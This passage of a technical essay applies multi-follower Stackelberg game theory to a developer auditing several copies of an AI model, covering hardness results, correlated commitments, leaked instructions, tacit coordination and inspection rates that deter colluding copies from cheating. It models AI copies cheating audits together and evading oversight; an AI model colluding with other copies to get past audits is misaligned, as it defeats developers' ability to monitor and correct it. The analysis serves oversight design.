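The leader has no decision to make in either version, so all the difficulty comes from finding the followers' best or worst equilibrium. Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček (2021) mention this obstacle in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* when they explain why they consider only one follower.

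A leader who does have a choice may be unable to tell which actions are worth considering. In another game by Basilico and colleagues, she has a safe action that gives every player 1/4. Her other action starts the formula game, in which she gets 0 if both followers opt out and 1 otherwise. Under the optimistic rule, she should take the safe action exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so deciding whether she can discard the safe action is NP-hard.

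### Followers who do not randomise

Mixed equilibria are hard to find even without a leader, but if followers use only pure strategies, the leader's best commitment is easy to compute under the optimistic rule. Coniglio and colleagues go through the followers' joint actions one at a time. For each, they solve a linear program to find the leader's best commitment among those that make the joint action a Nash equilibrium. With n followers and m actions each, there are m^n joint actions. That number grows fast with n, but the payoff table is even larger, so the method runs in time polynomial in the size of the table.

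However, following the optimistic answer can leave the leader with much less than she could have guaranteed. In one of their examples, she plays one of two actions with probability ρ. The followers have one equilibrium that exists for every ρ and gives her 1 + 99ρ, and another that exists only at ρ = 1/2 and gives her 200. (The example has a free parameter, set to 100 here.) Under the optimistic rule, she chooses ρ = 1/2. If the followers settle on the first equilibrium, or if her actual probability differs slightly from 1/2, she gets about 50.5. Choosing ρ = 1 would have guaranteed her 100.

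The pessimistic problem is NP-hard with two followers, and the difficulty here is in choosing the commitment. Once the leader has fixed her commitment, she can easily find the worst pure equilibrium by scanning the m^n joint actions and testing each for a profitable deviation.

Coniglio and colleagues show this with a game built from a graph, a set of r points with links between some pairs. The leader picks a point at random, and two followers each pick a point. The followers' choices form a pure equilibrium exactly when both pick the same point and the leader picks that point with at least some small probability c. The leader gets 0 if she picks the same point as the followers, gets 1 if she picks a point with no link to theirs, and loses more than 1/c if she picks a point linked to theirs.

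To avoid the large loss, she must randomise only over points with no links between them. If she spreads her probability evenly over J such points, the followers meet at one of them, she picks the same one with probability 1/J, and she gets 1 − 1/J on average. Anyone who can compute her best guarantee can therefore work out the size of the largest set of unlinked points, which is a classic NP-hard problem. With three points and one link, the largest such set has two points and her guarantee is 1/2.

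The leader can make any non-empty set of the r meeting points the set of equilibria by choosing which points to pick with probability at least c. There are 2^r − 1 such sets, more than a million for 20 points. The worst equilibrium for her may differ from set to set, so a small change in her commitment can change which equilibrium is worst.

With three followers, a second reduction also rules out approximation. The leader's probabilities encode a true-or-false assignment to the r variables of a formula. Her guarantee is 1 if some assignment satisfies the formula, and less than 1/2^r if none does.

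### An exact algorithm for the pessimistic case

Coniglio and colleagues propose an exponential-time algorithm that still solves the problem when the followers play pure strategies. It searches over the possible sets of equilibria. For each set, it considers the region of commitments that produce exactly those equilibria. The leader's payoff from a commitment in that region is her lowest payoff across the set, and she can find the best commitment there with a mixed-integer linear program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers).

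With m^n joint actions there are 2^(m^n) sets to consider. For two followers with three actions each, that is 512. With five actions each, it is more than 33 million. A branch-and-bound version usually avoids most of them:

1. Start with one joint action and split the problem into two cases, one in which it is an equilibrium and one in which it is not.
2. In each case, find the leader's best commitment while ignoring every joint action whose status is undecided. This can only overstate her payoff.
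3. Scan the joint actions for an equilibrium at that commitment that gives her less. If there is one, split the case again on that joint action. If there is none, the payoff is correct.
4. Drop any case whose overstated payoff is no better than the best correct payoff so far.

The best value may lie at the edge of a region, where a new and worse equilibrium appears. In one example, the leader gets 5 + 5ρ when ρ is below 1/2 but only 1 when ρ is 1/2 or more, so she can get as close as she likes to 7.5 but never reach it. The algorithm then returns a commitment that gives her a value within any margin she chooses of 7.5. At ρ = 0.49, she gets 7.45.

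### Which kinds of structure help

Polymatrix structure alone does not make the problem easier. The formula game is already polymatrix, since the leader adds up one payoff from each follower and the followers play only each other. Polymatrix games also have short descriptions, with only one small table for each pair of players. Scanning all m^n joint actions then no longer takes polynomial time in the length of the description, which is why even the optimistic problem for pure strategies becomes hard when the number of followers is not fixed.

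It helps more if the followers do not affect each other's payoffs. De Nittis and colleagues give the example of a guard who patrols an airport, a bank and a church while two gangs each choose one to rob. Each gang's best response depends only on the guard's strategy, so which equilibrium the gangs reach is uncertain only when a gang has tied best responses. The guard, who is the leader, can go through all nine combinations of targets. With ten gangs there are 59,049 combinations, and the problem becomes hard because a single patrol schedule has to suit many different opponents. This is mathematically the same problem as facing one follower whose type the leader does not know.

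The leader's best commitment in a congestion game is easy to compute when all players can choose from the same resources and each resource gets worse for its users as more players choose it. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that the leader then gains nothing by randomising, and that a simple greedy algorithm finds the best commitment. If the players have different resources available, the problem is not in Poly-APX, even when the leader has only one action and resources still get worse with use. As in the formula game, the difficulty then lies entirely in finding the followers' best or worst equilibrium.

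Crowding has the opposite effect in the two-agent inspection game, where each agent gains more from cheating when the other cheats too. The easy case covers followers who prefer to avoid choosing the same action, but collusion is a concern mainly when they don't have that preference.

### What a leader can check

Suppose a developer has drafted an audit policy and wants to know what it guarantees against n copies of a model, each with m actions. How hard the guarantee is to compute depends on what she assumes about the copies.

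| Assumption | How she can check one commitment |
|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium, worst for her | No polynomial-time method unless P = NP, even for two followers |
| Pure Nash equilibrium, worst for her | Scan m^n joint actions and test each for deviations |
| Correlated equilibrium, worst for her | Solve one linear program with m^n variables |
| Merged follower | Scan m^n joint actions for the one with the highest joint payoff |

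The entry for mixed equilibria follows from the formula game, where the leader has only one commitment to check. To confirm that it guarantees her a payoff of 2, she must in effect prove that no assignment satisfies the formula. A bad equilibrium is easy to verify once someone has found it, because she only has to compare each follower's strategy with its alternatives. Red-teaming a policy by searching for bad equilibria can therefore show that it fails, but a search that finds none proves little unless it was exhaustive.

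If a satisfying assignment in the formula game is hard for the leader to find, it is presumably hard for the followers too, and they may never reach the equilibrium she fears. A guarantee that covers that equilibrium may therefore be too cautious as a forecast of what they will do. Relying on this would be risky, though, because followers might drift into an equilibrium through repeated play without solving for it.

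Checking a commitment against a merged follower is much simpler. In the two-agent inspection game, the leader has only four joint actions to compare, and at an 11% inspection rate the agents' joint payoff is highest when both cheat. Her best commitment can also be computed, because the one-follower method applies to a merged follower with m^n actions.

But a policy that is safe against a merged follower may still fail against separate ones. A merged follower picks what is best for the followers as a group, while followers acting separately may do something worse for both themselves and the leader. A leader who wants to guard against every Nash equilibrium can compute her worst correlated equilibrium instead, since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated one. Basilico and colleagues use the same fact to get an upper bound on the leader's payoff. When she cannot randomise, their algorithm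 computes her payoff in the best correlated equilibrium for each of her actions and skips the actions for which even that payoff is too low.

The correlated check may be too pessimistic, since it includes equilibria that followers can reach only with a shared signal. This is not a drawback for a developer who cannot rule out such signals.

### Small games and games with structure

NP-hardness is about how running time grows with size for the hardest games in a large family, so a particular game in that family can still be easy to solve. The two-agent inspection game belongs to an NP-hard family, but solving it takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

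Basilico and colleagues tested how large a game exact methods can solve under the optimistic rule. They generated games with random payoffs and gave each run one hour on a single processor core. With two followers playing mixed strategies, the largest games they solved exactly had 9 actions per player, or 15 in polymatrix games. With five followers, they report solution times for games with up to 4 actions per player, or 7 in polymatrix games.

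When the solver ran out of time, it still gave a commitment and an upper bound on the best possible value. With two followers, the bound was at most 35% above the commitment's value in games with up to 40 actions per player, and less than 30% above it in polymatrix games with up to 50. Theory allows a much larger gap, and the authors call the result surprising. If the leader cannot randomise, the largest games they solved exactly had 20 actions per player, or 50 in polymatrix games.

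They had no exact method for the pessimistic rule with mixed strategies, only a heuristic search. In random games with up to five actions per player, the commitments it found gave the leader nearly as much in the followers' equilibrium that was worst for her as she could get under the optimistic rule. This is encouraging, but we can probably infer little about audits from random games, because their payoffs don't systematically reward followers for misbehaving together, as the inspection game's payoffs do.

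Coniglio and colleagues tested their pessimistic algorithms on random games in which the followers play pure strategies. Games with two followers had up to 70 actions per player, and games with three or four followers had up to 15.

Unlike these test games, a developer's problem is likely to have few actions but many followers. Fifty copies that can each comply or cheat have 2^50 joint actions, about 10^15, which is too many to check one by one. But if the copies are interchangeable and payoffs depend only on how many cheat, there are only 51 cases. If the copies fall into five groups of ten with different permissions, there are 11^5 = 161,051 cases, which a computer can still check.

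## Can the leader gain by coordinating the followers herself?

The leader could tell each follower what to do, instead of announcing a policy and leaving the followers to settle on an equilibrium among themselves, as she has so far. Conitzer and Korzhyk call this committing to a correlated strategy. The leader announces a probability distribution over joint actions, each of which specifies an action for her and for every follower. She then draws one joint action, privately tells each follower its part, and plays hers. A follower knows the distribution and its own instruction, but not what she told the others or what she will do.

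The leader therefore acts as the mediator in a correlated equilibrium, except that only the followers need an incentive to obey, because she has committed to her own strategy.

### The linear program

Write s for a joint action, p(s) for its probability and uᵢ for player i's payoff, with the leader as player 1. For a follower i, split s into its own action sᵢ and everyone else's actions s₋ᵢ, including the leader's. She solves:

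- maximise Σ p(s) u₁(s), summing over all joint actions s,
- subject to Σ p(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) ≤ Σ p(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ), summing over s₋ᵢ, for every follower i and every pair of its actions sᵢ and sᵢ′,
- with all p(s) non-negative and summing to 1.

The second line contains the obedience constraints. Suppose follower i hears the instruction sᵢ. Dividing both sides by the total probability of that instruction turns the p's into the follower's beliefs about what everyone else will do. The right side is then its expected payoff from obeying, and the left side is its expected payoff from switching to sᵢ′ while the others obey. If the leader never gives sᵢ, both sides are zero and the constraint has no effect. The last line makes p a probability distribution.

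With n players and m actions each, the program has m^n variables and (n − 1)m(m − 1) obedience constraints. The payoff table already has n × m^n entries, so the program is only polynomially larger than the table and can be solved in time polynomial in the table's size. Under Nash play, the problem is hard even with two followers. The followers must also randomise independently, which is a condition on products of probabilities that a linear program cannot express.

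Each extra follower with two actions doubles the length of the table. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2019) extends the model to several leaders, any of whom may opt out and become a follower. For games with a compact description, it gives a way to compute a stable commitment in time polynomial in the number of players, provided the best correlated equilibrium can also be found in polynomial time.

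Whether signals matter depends on the game. Conitzer and Korzhyk generated 50 games of each of eleven kinds, with ten actions per player, and checked whether the solver's commitment correlated the players' actions. In games with random payoffs, it did so in 84% of cases with three players and 98% with four. It never did so in majority-voting games or in games where payoffs depend on the least effort anyone makes. These percentages may overstate the need for signals, since a solver may return a correlated strategy when an uncorrelated one is just as good.

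### A manager, a lion and a photographer

Conitzer and Korzhyk's example has a wildlife refuge with two open sites, A and B. The manager, who is the leader, goes to A or B. The lion goes to A, B or a hiding place (C). The photographer goes to A or B, or stays at home (D).

- The manager gets 2 if she is where the lion is, 1 if the lion is at the other open site, and 0 if it hides.
- The lion gets 1 if it meets nobody and 0 otherwise.
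- The photographer gets 2 if he is where the lion is, 1 if he stays at home, and 0 if he goes out and misses it.

The manager's best plan is to toss a coin to choose her own site, send the lion to the other one, and always tell the photographer to stay at home. She gets 1. The lion meets nobody, so it gets 1, the most it can get. The photographer always hears the same instruction, so he learns nothing from it. If he went to A, he would find the lion half the time and get 2 × 1/2 = 1 on average, which is what he gets at home.

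No other plan gives the manager more. The lion can always get a payoff of 1 by hiding, so it will not obey an instruction that carries any risk of company, and the manager can never get her payoff of 2.

Commitment is essential here. When the coin sends the manager to A, she knows that the lion is at B, and she would rather go there. Without commitment she would, and the lion would hide. Every correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game gives her 0.

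Now suppose the manager can commit to a mixed strategy but cannot send signals. If she visits both sites with positive probability, the lion risks meeting her at either one, so it hides and she gets 0. She can do better by committing to one site, say B. The lion is then willing to go to A if the photographer is certain to stay away. If the lion goes there with probability q, the photographer expects 2q at A and 1 at home, so he stays at home only if q is at most 1/2. The manager's payoff is q, so she gets 1/2 in the equilibrium where the lion goes to A as often as possible, and 0 in the equilibrium where it always hides.

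Signals therefore raise the manager's best payoff from 1/2 to 1, but they don't raise the payoff she is guaranteed. The linear program assumes that both followers obey, although the lion is indifferent between obeying and hiding, and the photographer between staying at home and going out. If the lion hides, the manager gets 0.

### When an instruction leaks

The plan works because the photographer doesn't know where the lion is. Suppose he can see the lion's instruction. If the lion obeys, the photographer follows the lion and gets 2 instead of 1. The lion foresees this and hides.

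The manager can't fix this with a cleverer set of signals. Whatever the lion has heard, it goes only to a site that it knows the manager will avoid, so each instruction leaves it at most one site to visit. The photographer can tell from the instruction which site that is. He stays at home only if the lion goes there at most half the time, so the manager again gets at most 1/2. If the photographer could foresee the lion's actual choice, and not just its instruction, he would follow the lion every time it came out. The lion would then never come out, and the manager would get 0.

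A partial leak hurts the manager less than a full one. Suppose the photographer has a hint that points to the lion's safe site with probability r, where r is at least 1/2. If the lion goes there with probability q, following the hint is worth 2qr to the photographer, so he stays at home if q is at most 1/(2r). At r = 0.6, the manager can still get about 0.83. However, a plan in which the lion always comes out fails if r exceeds 1/2.

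Other plans fail more suddenly, after a single leak. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) studies a sender who has private information and chooses what to tell each receiver. In one example, a seller knows whether a product is good or bad and privately advises three buyers, one of whom is very sceptical. The best private plan recommends a good product to everyone, but recommends a bad one to the sceptic only one time in a thousand. When the product is bad, the seller's expected payoff is about 0.9. If the sceptic reveals that he received no recommendation, the other two know that the product is bad, and the expected payoff falls to about 0.002.

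The plan is fragile because one message occurs only when the product is bad. Haghtalab and colleagues fix this by randomly withholding recommendations even when the product is good, so a missing recommendation no longer proves that the product is bad. The seller then keeps about 0.22 when the product is bad, whichever single message leaks.

How much the sender loses by protecting her plan against k leaks per receiver depends on what she wants. If each extra receiver who acts as she wants is worth more to her than the last, protection can cut her payoff by a factor of order 2^k. Once k is on the order of the logarithm of the number of receivers, she may do no better than with a public announcement. The factor is of order k if each extra receiver is worth less than the last. A developer who needs many copies to cooperate at once resembles the first sender, so she should not expect private instructions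 to keep their advantage over a public announcement when there are many leaks.

### Private instructions to copies of one model

Two copies with the same weights do not automatically know each other's instructions. A copy may be able to predict how another would react to each possible instruction. But if the developer draws the instructions with a random number generator outside the model, the copy can't work out from those predictions which instruction the other received.

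The secret is lost if the copies share a memory or a record of the job, or if a copy can reconstruct the rule that derives the instructions from the task. These cases correspond to the photographer seeing the lion's instruction. A plan that leaves some of the randomising to the copies is even more exposed. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether language models can converge on the same choice without communicating by using focal points, which are options that stand out from formally equivalent ones. If copies asked to pick at random all lean towards the same option, each can use its own choice to predict another's. The developer is then close to the case in which the manager gets 0, so she should do the randomising herself where she can.

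### Followers who deviate together

The lion loses 1 if the photographer turns up, so it has good reason to keep its instruction secret. In other games the followers gain by sharing what they know, and the obedience constraints don't protect the leader against this, because each one compares obeying only with switching alone, assuming everyone else obeys. In the two-agent inspection game at an 11% inspection rate, for example, an instruction to comply satisfies every constraint, but both agents gain if they ignore it together.

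Sending signals can even leave the leader worse off than sending none. In the game of the two sites, the leader can run the mediator's plan herself and lose only 5/7. But under that plan, she sends both followers to the same site only when she is guarding it. If the followers compare instructions and find that they match, they know the other site is unguarded and can meet there for 4 each. If the instructions differ, each site is equally likely to be guarded, and meeting at either is worth 5/2. On average she loses 5/7 × 4 + 2/7 × 5/2 = 25/7, or about 3.57. If she sent no signals and guarded each site half the time, she would lose at most 2.5.

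The leader might look for a plan that groups of followers, as well as individuals, would obey. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) defines a strong correlated equilibrium, in which the members of a coalition may share their recommendations and then choose a joint deviation. A distribution over recommendations qualifies if every such deviation leaves at least one member no better off. In the refuge, the manager's plan meets this condition for the two followers because the lion already gets its maximum payoff.

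Often, under every plan, some player or coalition can gain by deviating. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of the two players does better by defecting, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. A single player therefore gains by defecting from any plan with some cooperation, and if the plan has none, the pair gains by switching to cooperation together. The paper also shows that with three players, sometimes no plan meets even a weaker standard, which counts only deviations that the coalition would stick to.

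One proposal is to minimise the temptation to deviate instead of removing it. The temptation is defined as the largest average gain per member that any coalition can get by deviating. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs between 0 and 1, it is lowest when a coin toss decides which player cooperates while the other defects. Either player alone, or the two together, can then gain an average of 0.1 per member.

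How hard this is to compute depends on how a coalition's gain is measured. Averaging the members' gains gives a linear program whose size is polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Taking the smallest gain of any member is closer to the definition of a strong correlated equilibrium, but the resulting problem is NP-hard even to approximate, including in games with small tables. The average suits followers who can compensate one another; otherwise the smallest gain is the natural measure.

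### Adding payments

A leader may also be able to reward followers for obeying her. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who can commit both to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. Each payment adds to a follower's payoff and reduces the leader's by the same amount.

With private signals, each obedience constraint gains a term for the payment. The program stays linear if its variable is the payment multiplied by the probability of the instruction. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the leader only needs to pay each follower for following its own instruction, and gains nothing by making the payment also depend on what the others do. But the proof assumes that followers deviate one at a time, so bounties for reporting others might still help against followers who deviate together.

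In the refuge, the manager can guarantee her best case with small payments. Suppose she keeps the coin-toss plan and pays the lion and the photographer 0.01 each for obeying. The lion does worse by going where the manager is than by hiding, so it is at A at most half the time, and the same holds for B. The photographer therefore expects at most 1 from going out and 1.01 from staying at home, so he stays at home. The lion then gets 1.01 by obeying and 1 by hiding, so it obeys. This is the only equilibrium, and the manager gets 0.98.

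She can also give up secrecy altogether. Suppose she announces that she will be at A and pays the lion 1.01 to join her. The lion gets 1.01 there whatever the photographer does, and at most 1 anywhere else. The leader gets 2 − 1.01 = 0.99. The photographer also comes and gets 2, but this doesn't reduce the leader's payoff, and the two followers can't raise either one's payoff by deviating together.

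| What the manager does | Best equilibrium for her | Worst equilibrium for her |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed commitment | 1/2 | 0 |
| Private signals | 1 | 0 |
| Signals, but the photographer sees the lion's | 1/2 | 0 |
| Private signals and 0.01 to each for obeying | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| No signals and 1.01 to the lion for joining her | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Paying followers sometimes costs the leader more than inspecting them. In the inspection game with one agent, paying the agent 1 to comply and never inspecting would cost her ten times as much as inspecting with probability 10%. She also needs to offer something the follower values. A developer can attach rewards to outcomes during training, but a deployed model with fixed weights gains nothing from a promised reward unless it already has an aim that the developer can help it achieve.

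Sauerberg and Oesterheld's results on computing the best combination of strategy and payments follow much the same pattern as the results without payments.

| Setting | Pure commitment | Mixed commitment |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Two followers, Nash equilibrium best for the leader | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Three players who commit in turn | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Any number of followers, private signals | Polynomial | Polynomial |
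| One follower with a hidden type | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| One follower, and only the leader has a hidden type | NP-hard | Polynomial |

A type is a private characteristic that fixes a player's payoffs. The result for a follower with a hidden type requires a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and it holds even if the leader has only one action and so chooses only the payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove it by showing that a seller's pricing problem is a special case of the leader's problem. The seller offers many goods to a customer who will buy at most one, and doesn't know how much the customer values each good. Lowering a price corresponds to raising the payment for an action. A payment large enough to persuade one type to take an action may be more than another type needs, or may draw that other type away from an action the leader prefers.

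A developer who does not know what her model wants faces this problem even with a single copy, and private signals do not help her. As with the guard and the gangs, the difficulty comes from the large number of possible types, so she can still compute her best commitment if she has narrowed them down to a few.

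## When does collusion among followers hurt the leader?

Followers collude when they jointly choose actions that benefit them and go against the leader's interest. In some games, they gain nothing by colluding. Suppose the leader monitors two agents, and each agent's payoffs are the same as in the one-agent inspection game (1 for cheating uninspected, −9 for cheating when inspected), regardless of what the other agent does. The leader inspects each agent slightly more than 10% of the time.

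Any plan the agents make gives each of them some probability of cheating. If the leader inspects an agent with probability x, the agent's expected payoff is its probability of cheating times (1 − 10x), which is negative when x exceeds 1/10. Each agent then does best by complying, just as it would without a plan. The agents could use a shared coin toss to correlate their actions, but the correlation wouldn't change either agent's expected payoff. Side payments don't help either, because any cheating lowers the agents' combined expected payoff.

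The argument works for any number of followers if their payoffs are separable, meaning each follower's payoff depends only on its own action and its own chance of inspection. No joint plan can then give a follower more than it can get by choosing its own best action, so the leader can treat the game as n separate one-follower problems.

A follower's chance of inspection here means its chance given everything it knows when it acts. Suppose the two agents work in turn, and the leader inspects each with probability 11% but never inspects both. If the first agent has been inspected and can tell the second, the second knows it is safe and cheats. This news would not help the second agent if the leader decided independently whether to inspect each one. A leader who relies on separable payoffs should therefore make these decisions independently, or ensure that followers learn nothing about them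 before acting.

### A bonus for cheating together

In the two-agent inspection game, payoffs are not separable, because each agent gains an extra 4 if both cheat and the leader inspects neither. This makes cheating complementary, meaning it is worth more to one agent when the other cheats too.

Let x be the probability that she inspects a given agent, and b the probability that she inspects both. She inspects neither with probability 1 − 2x + b. If both agents cheat, each therefore expects

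1 − 10x + 4(1 − 2x + b) = 5 − 18x + 4b.

The payoff from complying is 0, so she deters joint cheating when this expression is negative. The rate she needs depends on how often her two inspections coincide.

- If she never inspects both at once, b = 0 and the payoff is 5 − 18x. It reaches zero at x = 5/18, or about 0.278.
- If she inspects independently, b = x² and the payoff is 5 − 18x + 4x². It reaches zero at about 0.297.
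- If she inspects both or neither, b = x and the payoff is 5 − 14x. It reaches zero at x = 5/14, or about 0.357.

When both agents comply, she pays 1 for each inspection, so her cost is 2x.

| What she prepares for | Rate per agent | Her cost |
|---|---|---|
| Followers settle on the honest equilibrium | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Joint cheating, never inspecting both | 0.278 | 0.556 |
| Joint cheating, independent inspections | 0.297 | 0.595 |
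| Joint cheating, inspecting both or neither | 0.357 | 0.714 |

As in the game with one agent, she should go slightly above each rate to break the tie. The rates also assume that neither agent learns about her inspections before it acts.

Inspecting both agents at once is wasteful here because a single inspection destroys the bonus for both. The leader reduces the chance that both agents escape by spreading her inspections out. This gives a developer a reason not to audit some batches of related work in full while leaving others untouched, though auditing a batch together may have advantages that the game leaves out.

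The leader gives up about 0.36 more to deter joint cheating than to deter an agent that cheats alone. If she inspects at a 10% rate and both agents cheat, she expects to lose 19.2. Preparing for collusion is therefore worthwhile if she thinks its probability is above 2%.

An inspection rate between 10% and 27.8% gives the leader weaker protection. Suppose she never inspects both agents at once. At a rate of 11%, an agent gains from cheating if it thinks the other will cheat with a probability of more than about 3%. At 20%, the threshold is 42%. The higher rate may well deter agents that have to guess what the other will do, but it won't deter agents that can count on each other to cheat.

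The required inspection rate also rises with the number of agents. Suppose the leader inspects each of n agents independently at rate x, and whenever two agents both cheat uninspected, each gains 4 more. If all cheat, each expects 1 − 10x + 4(n − 1)(1 − x)². To make this negative, the leader needs a rate of about 0.39 with three agents and 0.62 with ten. With separable payoffs, a rate of 0.1 would still be enough for ten agents.

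### When a coalition does no better than separate followers

In this game, the leader needs the same rate to rule out the worst Nash equilibrium as to deter full collusion. Joint cheating is a Nash equilibrium if neither agent would rather comply while the other cheats. Full collusion is profitable if both agents prefer joint cheating to joint compliance. An agent that complies gets 0 whatever the other does, so both conditions compare the payoff from joint cheating with 0. A leader who already plans for the worst Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't need a higher rate to deter collusion.

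Whether collusion hurts the leader depends on an honest agent's payoff when its partner cheats. The next table compares the two-agent inspection game with three variants, assuming the leader never inspects both agents.

| What one agent's cheating does to the other | Rate against the worst Nash equilibrium | Rate against full collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adds 4 if the other also cheats and she inspects neither | 0.278 | 0.278 |
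| Gives the other 4 if she misses the cheat, whatever the other does | 0.100 | 0.357 |
| Adds 4 as in the second row, and costs an honest partner 2 | 0.389 | 0.278 |

In the third row, each agent would like the other to cheat but prefers to comply itself. Separate agents comply at any rate above 0.1, but agents that act as one follower count each other's gains and cheat until the rate reaches 0.357. A bounty for reporting a cheating partner has a similar effect, since it gives separate agents more reason to be honest but gives a colluding pair no reason to change.

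In the fourth row, collusion helps the leader. At a rate of 0.3, both agents lose 0.4 if they both cheat, but an agent that complies alone loses 2. If each expects the other to cheat, both cheat to avoid the larger loss. Agents that could choose jointly would agree to comply.

Whether collusion hurts the leader therefore depends on how one follower's cheating changes the other followers' payoffs. A developer can consider this for a particular task before studying the model. If two copies are summarising unrelated documents, their payoffs may be close to separable. But if both copies must approve the same change to a program, a bad change gets through only when both approve it, so the inspection game with the bonus describes the task better.

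### Strong and coalition-proof equilibria

A Nash equilibrium requires only that no follower can gain by deviating alone. In 1959, Aumann proposed a stricter standard, the strong Nash equilibrium, in which no coalition of any size can make all its members better off by deviating while everyone else's strategy stays the same.

Suppose the leader inspects each follower with probability 0.2 and never inspects both. Both complying is a Nash equilibrium, but not a strong one, because both followers would gain by cheating together, which would give them 1.4 each. Both cheating is a strong equilibrium. If the probability of inspecting each follower is above 0.278, both complying is the strong equilibrium instead.

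Strong equilibrium can be too strict a standard, because it counts a joint deviation even if the coalition would not stick to it. In one variant of the game, an agent's undetected cheating gives the other agent 4, whatever the other does. At a rate of 0.2, each agent gets 2.2 if both cheat, but an agent that promised to cheat and then complied would get 3.2. Joint cheating is therefore unstable, yet its possibility still prevents joint compliance from being a strong equilibrium. This variant has no strong equilibrium. It has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Moreno and Wooders (1996) use to make the same objection in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*.

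A less demanding standard comes from Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, who consider players that can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. An agreement is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. The definition of "self-enforcing" builds up from small coalitions to large ones:

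1. Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing.
2. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all of that group.

At a rate of 0.2, both agents complying is coalition-proof in the variant with no strong equilibrium, because each agent would be tempted to back out of joint cheating. It is not coalition-proof in the original game, where joint cheating is self-enforcing.

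Bernheim and colleagues' standard applies to players who randomise separately. Moreno and Wooders extend it to correlated strategies, arguing that players who can talk can also link their choices. In their model, a mediator draws the actions and normally sends each player a sealed instruction. A coalition may hand its unopened instructions to a second mediator, who reads them and issues new ones. The members plan the deviation before they see any instruction, and cannot talk afterwards.

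The extension matters in a version of Farina's penny game. Players 1 and 2 each win a penny from player 3 if all three coins match, and each lose a penny to player 3 otherwise. None of the Nash equilibria is coalition-proof. For example, if everyone randomises evenly, players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average, but they could break even by both showing heads. The game does have a coalition-proof agreement, in which players 1 and 2 both show the result of a single coin toss and player 3 tosses her own coin. Some games have no coalition-proof agreement, even with correlated strategies.

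Moreno and Wooders also prove that an outcome is coalition-proof if it is the only one left after repeatedly removing strictly dominated actions (those that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do). In the two-agent inspection game, the leader can make full compliance the only outcome left by inspecting the agents at different rates. Suppose she inspects the first agent with probability 0.33 and the second with probability 0.11, and never inspects both. Even if both cheat, the first agent expects 1 − 3.3 + 4 × 0.56 = −0.06, so it complies whatever the second does. The second then expects −0.1 from cheating alone, so it complies too. She makes 0.44 inspections on average, compared with 0.556 when she inspects the agents equally often.

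The leader can rely on this saving only if the agents cannot share their gains. If both cheat under this policy, the second agent gains 2.14 and the first loses 0.06, so the second could compensate the first and still come out ahead. Two agents that care about their total payoff would therefore cheat. With no double inspections, their total payoff from joint cheating is 10 minus 18 times the sum of the two inspection rates, so that sum must be at least 5/9 to deter them, however the leader divides it.

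The protection that coalition-proofness offers against copies of one model therefore depends on the copies' goals. If each copy pursues its own payoff, as when training rewards each run separately, a joint plan may fail because some members gain by backing out. If all the copies pursue the same outcome, no member has a reason to back out, and the developer should use the rates for full collusion.

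### How much coordination collusion needs

Followers can coordinate to different degrees. With the least coordination, each follower chooses its own strategy based on what it expects the others to do. At the next level, followers are certain to use the same strategy, even though they have never communicated and each randomises separately. If they can agree on strategies in advance, they can take different roles. If they also share a random signal, they can correlate their random choices. With full communication, they can also tell each other what they learn up to the moment they act.

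The first three games in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) show how much each of these degrees of collusion helps a coalition. Each is a symmetric zero-sum game in which one player faces a coalition of the other two. The coalition is asynchronous if its members agree on their probabilities beforehand but draw their actions separately, and synchronous if they can draw them jointly.

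In "odd man out", each player shows one or two fingers. If one player differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. In "odd man in", each of the two matching players pays 1 to the odd one instead. The third game has the same payments as odd man in, but each player chooses rock, paper or scissors, and nobody pays if all three choices differ. The table gives the lone player's expected payoff when she plays her best reply to the coalition's best strategy. In the first row, all three players play the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

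| Degree of coordination | Odd man out | Odd man in | Rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same strategy, separate draws | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Roles agreed in advance, separate draws | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Shared random signal | −1 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Full communication | −1 | −1 | −2/3 |

The coalition in odd man out wants its members to match without being predictable. They can't do this with separate draws, so agreeing on roles doesn't help, and all of their gain from colluding comes from sharing a coin. In odd man in, the members want to differ, and they only need to agree on roles. If one always shows one finger and the other always shows two, the lone player is certain to match one of them. With rock, paper and scissors, the best agreement without a shared signal is for one member always to choose rock while the other chooses paper or scissors with equal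 probability. They do better still with a shared signal, which lets them draw evenly from all three pairs of different choices.

The second row is zero because the lone player can use any strategy that both members use. All three players are then in the same position, and since the game is zero-sum, each expects 0. Members who must use identical strategies with separate draws therefore never gain an advantage over the lone player in this kind of game.

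Buck and colleagues also generated random three-player games with four actions each. On average, the coalition's best separate draws gave it 53% of what it could gain from joint draws. The share varied widely, with many games at or near each extreme, so the average is a poor guide to any particular game.

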